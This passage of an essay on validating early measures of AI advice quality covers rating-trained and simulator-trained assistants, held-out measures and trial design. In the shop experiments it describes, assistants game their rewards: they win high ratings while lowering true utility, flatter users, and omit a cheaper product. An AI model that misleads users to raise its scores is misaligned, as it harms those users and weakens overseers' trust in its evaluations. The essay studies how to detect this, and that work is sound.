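| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
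| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between a harmful assistant and a helpful one. The study found a correlation between first ratings and true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant but not for the other. Training on the rating may have destroyed its value as a measure, though with about 100 people per assistant, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

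### When the simulator becomes the surrogate

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model are less dangerous than errors in a user's expectations, because the assistant's words don't influence the simulation, so it has no incentive to distort it. This is true of exaggeration, since praising an option doesn't change its simulated result. But advice also influences which option people choose. If the simulator overestimates what data analysts will earn, training will favour telling people to become data analysts, because evaluators will see simulated successes and approve. The simulator's forecast is then the surrogate, and training rewards advice that scores well because of the forecast's errors.

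This mattered little in the shop, where a list of features determined whether a purchase was a success, but no such list exists for whether someone will be glad they retrained for a new job.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one behaviour above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when a system can choose from a large enough range of behaviour. Restricting the choice to a finite list doesn't restore the guarantee that exists for reward measures. However, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while a relaxed version of the guarantee still holds.

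Liang and colleagues' theory supports using long simulations. With a discount factor of γ per year, stopping after n years can leave out up to γⁿ of the largest possible total benefit. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, a one-year simulation could miss up to 90% of that total and a six-year simulation up to 53%. But longer simulations also give the simulator's errors more time to build up.

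Hindsight training also failed in a subtler way. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. Customers found out only about the product they bought, so this customer had no reason to complain. Someone whose retraining goes fairly well is in the same position, because they never see the career they would have had with better advice. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the evaluator full information about all the products, but doing the same for careers would require the simulator to forecast every path the person didn't take.

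The simulated people may be unrealistic too. In ten shopping scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B always preferred the same shop as most human participants, and 95% of its actions matched theirs. But tutoring seems harder to simulate. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) had AI models play students with a particular misconception. The models responded about equally to feedback whether or not it addressed the misconception. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to be less faithful, since they worked out the answer themselves instead of reasoning as the student would. An assistant that practised on equally unrealistic simulated career changers couldn't learn to fit its advice to the person.

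Two other papers from 2026 develop parts of this approach. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained assistants that differed only in which simulated user they had practised with, then tested each one with the other simulators. This can reveal whether an assistant has only learned to do well with one simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, small assistants did better on a separate checklist when the reward came from the simulated user than when it came from an outside AI judge. Both papers evaluate how well assistants handle users' tasks, not what happens to users years later.

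Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode that rewards delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards goals. They acknowledge that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the delay grows, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Their paper doesn't solve this problem.

### Keeping some measures out of training

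A developer can record several early measures and reward only some of them. If the rewarded measures improve while an unrewarded one, called a *held-out measure*, stays flat or gets worse, the training has probably gone wrong. True utility was the held-out measure in the shop experiments, where it fell as ratings rose.

For career advice, a developer might train the assistant on user ratings and keep a second measure out of training as a check. That measure could be users' new borrowing, or a short quiz on what their chosen course costs and how many of its graduates find work. A second question about satisfaction would be much less useful, because flattery would probably raise both scores.

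Held-out measures lose some of their independence once developers use them to choose models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions on ratings and releases the one with the best held-out score. The winner will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on that measure. If the measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the target outcome, the winner will be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average on that outcome. Measuring the winner again with new users would remove the part of this gap due to chance, but not the part due to real differences that raise the score without helping anyone, such as a tendency to talk users through the quiz answers.

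Choosing among 20 versions is much weaker optimization than training, and it will usually do more good than harm. But the effects accumulate if the developer builds each release on the last winner. A year of monthly releases would then involve 240 versions, with each winner passing on whatever raised its score. Staff will also adjust the training if a version does badly on a sycophancy test, and continue until one passes. OpenAI was sensible to add such tests, but a version that passes may still flatter people in ways the tests don't cover.

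A developer could limit this by holding back one measure until it has chosen a version, then using that measure only to decide whether to release it. Even then, if the version fails and the developer submits another, the measure has begun to influence which version is released. An outside evaluator could keep the measure secret and report only a pass or a fail, which gives the developer much less to optimise against than a score. However, after a fail, the developer would know that something was wrong with the advice but not what to fix.

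## What validating a surrogate for advice quality would require

Researchers who want to test an early measure of AI advice against outcomes years later could borrow most of their methods from medicine, labour economics and online platforms. The table shows what others have done and what would be new for AI advice. Everything in the last column is an untested proposal.

| Step | Precedent | New for AI advice |
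|---|---|---|
| Fix the question in advance | Protocols for medical trials | Defining a class of advice, such as advice on retraining |
| Collect trials with early and late measures | Cancer meta-analyses and a Danish trial of online job-search advice | Pooling trials of assistants with trials of human advisers |
| Predict each trial from the others | DoorDash's 196 experiments | Leaving out whole generations of models |
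| Vary how many people in an area get the advice | The Danish trial | Doing this with a chatbot that anyone can open |
| Match the evidence to the decision | German assessments of cancer drugs | Using a graded scale for harm as well as benefit |
| Release provisionally and follow up | Accelerated approval of drugs | Suspending the surrogate when its forecasts fail |

### Fixing the question in advance

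A surrogate can be valid for one treatment and outcome and useless for another, so researchers need to settle both before they see any results. A protocol for the retraining example might contain these choices:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | British adults who are thinking of moving to a new occupation |
| Advice | Whether to retrain, and for what |
| Comparison | A new version of the assistant, the current version, and no offer of either |
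| Target outcomes | Earnings in the fifth year, after loan repayments, and life satisfaction at five years |
| Surrogate | An index of enrolment, borrowing and confidence at three months |
| Decision | Whether to replace the current version |

Including a control group that is offered neither version makes the trial more expensive, but without one, researchers couldn't tell whether the better version helps people or merely does less harm than the other.

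The definitions have to be exact. Manyara and colleagues give the example of defining "blood pressure" as the average change in daytime systolic pressure two months after randomisation. "Confidence at three months" needs similar detail. Researchers should count the three months from the day of randomisation, because counting from the first conversation would leave out people who never opened the assistant.

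Without a fixed plan, analysts could search until they found a measure that seemed to work. Ten early measures, three follow-up dates and two target outcomes make 60 combinations. Even if none of the measures were related to the outcomes, about three combinations would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

### Collecting the trials

The best existing model for such a trial is a Danish experiment. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) tested online advice on everyone receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people. The experiment randomly varied what they saw on their personal page of the public employment service's website. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions of other suitable occupations, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the site.

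Benefit recipients had to log in every week and register their job applications, which gave the researchers an early measure. Government records supplied everyone's working hours and earnings for a year, including those of people who would not have answered a survey. A trial of a career assistant could do the same by recruiting through an employment service and asking participants for permission to use their tax records.

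The applications also show how easily a plausible surrogate could fail. People who received suggestions applied more often to the suggested occupations, while people who saw vacancy numbers concentrated on the occupations they were already looking for. People who saw both didn't systematically broaden or narrow their search. Yet all three kinds of advice raised earnings in regions where few people received it. How widely people searched would therefore have been a poor surrogate for the quality of career advice, because it had no consistent relation to the benefit.

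What Works Growth's *Providing online advice to job seekers at low cost* describes another trial, in which online advice led to more job interviews but had a negative estimated effect on finding a job. That estimate wasn't statistically significant, and so many people had dropped out that the sample was small. The result could mean that interviews are a poor surrogate for finding a job, or it could be noise. Official records would have made it easier to tell which.

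Trials of human advisers could supply long-term results sooner, because many of them finished years ago. But few recorded the measures that AI developers collect, and a chatbot may affect people differently from a careers adviser. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) says that researchers who pool different treatments should at least check whether the results vary between them. Once there are enough trials of assistants, analysts should therefore fit separate regression lines for human and AI advice. Until then, using the human trials to forecast an assistant's effects means assuming that the surrogate predicts long-term results in the same way for both.

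Developers could also withhold a feature, such as memory, from a small random group of users for several years. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven online platforms have run single-feature experiments lasting three months or more. Their workshop participants thought that even a few long experiments were very valuable for checking an existing surrogate, although learning a new one takes many more.

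Short experiments on existing users tend to over-represent heavy users and miss people who don't visit during the test. Someone who asks one career question a year might never appear in the data. Recruiting from a list of eligible people, as the Danish researchers did, avoids this problem.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose that, across trials, assistants' effects on the surrogate and on the target outcome have an observed correlation of 0.8. Statisticians usually calculate the interval around a correlation r from n trials by first converting it to another scale:

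z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.8 has a Fisher z of 1.10. With ten trials, the standard error of z is 0.38, so its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. The surrogate could therefore account for between 12% and 90% of the variation in the assistants' long-term effects.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials. The last column gives the observed correlation needed for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.85, the level IQWiG requires.

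| Trials | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 | Observed correlation needed to meet IQWiG's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.90 |

These figures assume that every trial measures its effects exactly, which would take very large trials. In a trial with N people in two equal groups, the standard error of an effect is about 2 / √N standard deviations. If the assistants' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, each trial would need 14,400 people for chance error to make up only a tenth of the variation in the trials' estimates, and forty trials would need 576,000. Smaller trials could still contribute if analysts corrected for the error, but the intervals would be wider than those in the table.

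If the true effects varied twice as much, 3,600 people per trial would be enough. This is a reason to test very different assistants and to include human advisers. But the more the treatments differ, the less likely one line is to fit them all.

Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often a good surrogate would pass IQWiG's tests. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and drugs that reduced the rates of death and disease progression by 30% each, the surrogate threshold effect gave proof only about 40% of the time. The drugs had to halve both rates for it to succeed more than 80% of the time. The correlation test succeeded even less often. This is expected if the simulation's correlation of 0.85 applied to the treatment effects, because few samples would put the whole confidence interval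 above the true value.

Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules. They suggest using the best estimate instead of the lower edge of the prediction band, which would let more surrogates pass, both good and bad. Whichever rule is right for drugs, advice from a chatbot probably has much smaller effects than a successful cancer drug, so five trials of an assistant would provide very little evidence about whether a surrogate is valid.

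### Predicting each trial from the others

A developer needs to forecast the result of the next trial, but a correlation measures how well a line fits the trials used to draw it. Analysts can test how well the line forecasts by leaving out one trial, fitting the line to the others, forecasting the missing result, and repeating this for each trial. The table shows the results for the four invented assistants from the first section.

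| Trial left out | Effect on confidence | Forecast using confidence | Average effect in the other three trials | Actual effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 points | +£462 | +£400 | £0 |
| B | +5 points | +£1,414 | +£500 | −£300 |
| C | +10 points | −£185 | £0 | +£1,200 |
| D | +25 points | +£300 | +£300 | +£300 |

Using confidence as the surrogate gives the wrong sign for trials B and C and a typical error (the root mean square) of £1,126, compared with £748 when predicting the average of the other three trials. Confidence is therefore worse than no surrogate, so a validation study should always report this comparison.

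Sign agreement needs a similar baseline. If 32 of 40 assistants help people and eight harm them, always predicting a benefit will be right 80% of the time but never identify a harmful assistant. Analysts should report separately how many of the eight harmful assistants the surrogate caught. Even catching all eight would leave some doubt, because a surrogate that misses a quarter of harmful assistants on average has a 10% chance of doing so.

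Analysts can test the surrogate threshold effect in the same way. They would leave out one trial at a time, recalculate the threshold, and count how many of the assistants that exceeded it improved the target outcome.

Leaving out one trial at a time lets later trials help forecast earlier ones, which can't happen in real use. Hartog and colleagues avoided this by ordering DoorDash's experiments by date, learning from the first 50 to 140, and forecasting the next 50. They point out that adding experiments doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts, because older ones may describe conditions that have since changed.

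DoorDash's long-term outcome took only 55 days to observe. If the outcome takes five years, the test also has to account for that delay. To simulate a decision made in 2035, analysts should use only trials that began by 2030, because later trials would not yet have five-year results.

### Different people and continued use

An early measure may predict later earnings for some users but not for others, because career advice that suits one person can be wrong for another. In the Danish trial, suggestions of new occupations mainly helped people who had been looking in occupations with poor prospects. Vacancy numbers worked better for people whose chosen occupations already had plenty of openings.

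Researchers can reduce this problem by recording people's qualifications, savings and job prospects before the first conversation. They could then report forecast errors for a few groups chosen in advance, such as people with and without a degree. This helps only partly because smaller groups give noisier estimates. A shared outcome such as life satisfaction lets researchers compare career advice with marriage advice, but each kind of advice would still need its own evidence that the surrogate works.

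People in the control group can use a rival assistant. If everyone in the treatment group uses the assistant being tested, and 60% of the control group uses a rival that helps just as much, the trial will show only 40% of the benefit of having an assistant. Researchers should ask both groups what other assistants they use. People may also consult the assistant for years, so researchers could randomise how long they have access, as Angelucci and colleagues did with the Mexican mental health app, to see whether continued use changes the relation between early and late outcomes.

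### Forecasting the effects of a new model

Consider again the invented line that predicts effects on life satisfaction:

predicted effect on life satisfaction = −0.05 + 0.4 × effect on progress

Assistants' actual effects scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all the trials tested versions of one underlying model, that scatter shows only how much those versions differ from one another. The whole line might be higher or lower for a new model.

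Suppose such shifts also have a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined scatter is then √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, and the surrogate threshold effect rises from 0.375 to about 0.48. But forty trials of one model provide no information about how large these shifts are. Four trials on each of ten models would be much more useful for estimating them. Analysts could then leave out all the trials of one model at a time and forecast them from the other nine.

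Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants expected surrogates to work only within one class of experiments and to become outdated as the experiments changed. At least one participant thought broader measures could work across classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling these views by comparing experiments that work through the same mechanisms.

Validating a surrogate for career advice would require recording what each assistant gets people to do, such as leave a job, enrol on a particular kind of course or take out a loan. Trials of earlier assistants are more likely to apply to a new model if it changes the same decisions in similar ways. If its effects on decisions follow a pattern not seen with any earlier assistant, the developer has no good basis for assuming that the relationship those trials found between the surrogate and long-term outcomes still holds.

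A developer could also keep one old version running for research and include it in each new trial. After a year, researchers would learn whether the three-month measures still predicted differences between the old and new models. They would have to assume that nothing unexpected happened over the following four years.

### Learning about harm without causing it

Researchers can't ethically give people advice that they expect to be harmful. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out dangerous responses and limited people to one conversation, partly for safety reasons. They also considered it ethically very difficult to vary the seriousness of people's problems experimentally. Trials therefore tend to compare good advice with slightly better advice, and a line fitted to their results may not predict the effects of bad advice well.

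Online platforms end clearly harmful experiments early. Sigerson and colleagues note that anyone who learns a surrogate from the remaining long experiments is therefore assuming that it predicts harm as accurately as it predicts benefit.

If a developer withdraws a version of its AI that it had given to a random group of users, it can still compare those users' later earnings with the control group's. This evidence would be limited, because people who used a bad version for a week may suffer no lasting effect.

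Researchers can also compare approaches that experts disagree about. For example, they could randomly assign people to an assistant that encourages retraining or one that urges caution, provided both give accurate information. Older trials of human advice can also help, since some well-meant programmes may have harmed people, as the Cambridge-Somerville study suggests. None of these methods would reveal much about rare but severe harms, for which developers need safety tests and incident reports instead of a surrogate.

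### Advice that changes the job market

Advice that works in a small trial can fail when everyone receives it. Suppose a town has 40 unfilled jobs for data analysts. If an assistant persuades 20 people to train as analysts, all of them may find work. If it persuades 200, at least 160 won't get one of those jobs, even though enrolments and course results may look just as good.

In the Danish study, Altmann and colleagues tested for this by randomly varying both who received advice and the share of job seekers who received it in each region. In regions where less than half received advice, people given suggestions or vacancy numbers worked and earned 8.5–9.5% more over the following year than the control group. (IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice* gives a more cautious figure of more than 5%.) The gain disappeared in regions where more than 75% received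 advice. Advised job seekers in those regions were applying for jobs in the same occupations as one another. When the researchers ignored these differences between regions, the effects looked fairly small overall.

People who received no advice weren't harmed, and may even have benefited. But in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues found that after another Danish programme began, unemployed people in the region who were not in it took longer to find jobs. A simple comparison of participants with non-participants would count that loss as part of the programme's benefit. Their model predicted that expanding the programme would leave society worse off, although an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would have supported expansion.

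A developer could vary what a popular chatbot suggests in different regions, even though it can't stop most people in a region from using it. It might suggest specific occupations to 20% of users in some regions and 80% in others, then check whether the surrogate predicts earnings equally well in both. If the surrogate doesn't, the assistant could spread its suggestions across more occupations. A regional experiment would still miss effects on national wages. The Danish trial lasted only a year, so it can't show whether employers eventually create more jobs when more people are qualified for them.

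### How much evidence each decision needs

Medical agencies don't agree on how much evidence a surrogate requires. Weir and Taylor cite a survey in which only 29 of 73 agencies that assess health treatments had guidance that mentioned surrogates. Britain's NICE sets no threshold, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*.

IQWiG grades its conclusions as proof, an indication or a hint. The grade depends partly on the reliability of the validation study, including whether the researchers searched systematically for trials and kept to similar diseases and treatments, and partly on the trial-level correlation. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* explains that a correlation is high if its whole confidence interval is above 0.85 and low if the whole interval is below 0.7. Any other correlation is medium, and the new drug's effect on the surrogate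 must then also exceed the threshold effect.

The table shows the strongest conclusion that IQWiG would draw about a drug that improved the surrogate. A low correlation never supports any conclusion.

| Reliability of the validation study | High correlation | Medium correlation, whole 95% interval beyond the threshold | Medium correlation, only the 80% interval beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
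| High | Proof | Proof | Indication |
| Limited | Indication | Indication | Hint |
| Moderate | Hint | Hint | Nothing |
| Low | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Few studies met this standard. IQWiG reviewed 15 publications on surrogates in colon cancer and six in breast cancer, and none consistently met its quality criteria. In 2011, it therefore declined to accept even disease-free survival in early colon cancer as a proven surrogate, despite high correlations.

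IQWiG designed its scale for claims that a drug helps patients. A developer could use a similar scale for three decisions about an assistant.

#### Stopping a bad release

Delaying a release needs the least evidence, because a mistaken delay usually does little harm. Suppose a good new version would raise users' earnings by £50 a year compared with the current one, and a bad version would lower them by £500. The developer should then delay the release whenever the chance that it is bad exceeds 50 / (50 + 500), or about 9%. A sharp increase in borrowing among people who used the new version could put the chance above that threshold, even if borrowing has not been validated as a surrogate.

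The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that a version is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a surrogate misses fewer than 10% of harmful versions, researchers would need to see it flag 29 harmful versions in a row. An ethical research programme is unlikely to include that many.

#### Ranking two versions

To rank versions, a developer needs evidence that versions with better early results also tend to have better late results. If two versions seem safe and cost about the same, the forecast of late results doesn't have to be very accurate, because the developer has to use one of them anyway.

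In the invented life satisfaction example, suppose one version improves progress at three months by 0.05 more than another. The line predicts a difference of 0.02 in later life satisfaction. The intercept of −0.05 is the same for both versions, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Each version's actual effect scatters around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the actual difference between two versions scatters around the predicted difference with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

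If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the version with the better early result will also have the better late result 61% of the time. With an early difference of 0.2, that rises to 87%. Chance error in the three-month results would lower both figures.

A choice that is right 61% of the time is better than tossing a coin, and the gains could add up over many releases. But the evidence wouldn't show that either version was better than having no assistant. The evidence would also become unreliable if the developer trained new versions to raise the surrogate, unless measures not used in training also improved.

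#### Claiming a long-term benefit

A company that tells people its assistant will improve their lives needs the strongest evidence. It should compare people who were offered the assistant with people who weren't. It should either measure the target outcome directly or use a surrogate whose validation would count as proof on IQWiG's scale and is based on trials with similar models and users.

Companies could still publish promising three-month results. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a similar arrangement for drugs in Germany. Companies can present results for a surrogate that is neither validated nor accepted through the threshold effect, but the committee that judges new drugs doesn't regard those results as proof of added benefit.

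### Using a surrogate before it is validated

Developers will keep releasing assistants while these trials run, so they need rules for using an unproven surrogate. Regulators can withdraw a drug that received accelerated approval, but an assistant will usually be retired before its five-year results arrive. If the results are bad, the developer needs to withdraw the surrogate instead, so that it doesn't use the same faulty measure to approve more assistants.

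A provisional scheme could work as follows:

1. Before a release, the developer records what the surrogate predicts for one, three and five years later, with a 95% prediction band.
2. It randomly assigns some eligible people to the new version and others to the old version or to no assistant.
3. It gives an outside organisation the forecasts and the means to follow both groups, and pays in advance for the full five years.
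4. The outside organisation publishes each result, even if the developer has retired the assistant.
5. If too many forecasts fail, the developer stops using the surrogate to choose releases and reviews the current assistant for the same problem.

Developers release new versions too often to follow every one for five years, but they could follow one or two a year, chosen at random. If they chose only the most important releases, as platforms tend to do with long experiments, they couldn't be sure the results applied to the rest.

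Researchers validating a surrogate also need to decide in advance how many missed forecasts are too many. A correct 95% band will miss about one result in 20, so a single miss is weak evidence against the surrogate. If the bands are correct, three or more misses in ten independent forecasts would happen only about 1% of the time. One clear case of serious harm should be enough to suspend the surrogate, even if the other forecasts were accurate.

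Sigerson and colleagues note that people making decisions often know how a new experiment differs from past ones and can reasonably adjust the forecast. For example, an expert might expect a recession to hurt people who had recently retrained. The developer should record any such adjustment before the results arrive, because otherwise it could explain away every failed forecast.

If several developers together started ten suitable trials every year from 2027, the first five-year results would arrive in 2032, and they would have results from forty trials in 2035. The models in those trials would then be five to eight years old. Even if the programme succeeded, developers would therefore have to assume that new models resemble old ones closely enough for the results to apply.

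That assumption needs checking again whenever a developer changes the underlying model, starts training on the surrogate or offers the assistant to a very different group of people. Small updates can also add up, so it would help if each validation expired after a fixed period, perhaps two years. The new check could begin with a one-year trial comparing old and new versions. If the early measures no longer predict the one-year differences, the developer should stop using them to rank versions. It could still use them as a warning sign for stopping a release, since that decision requires much less evidence.
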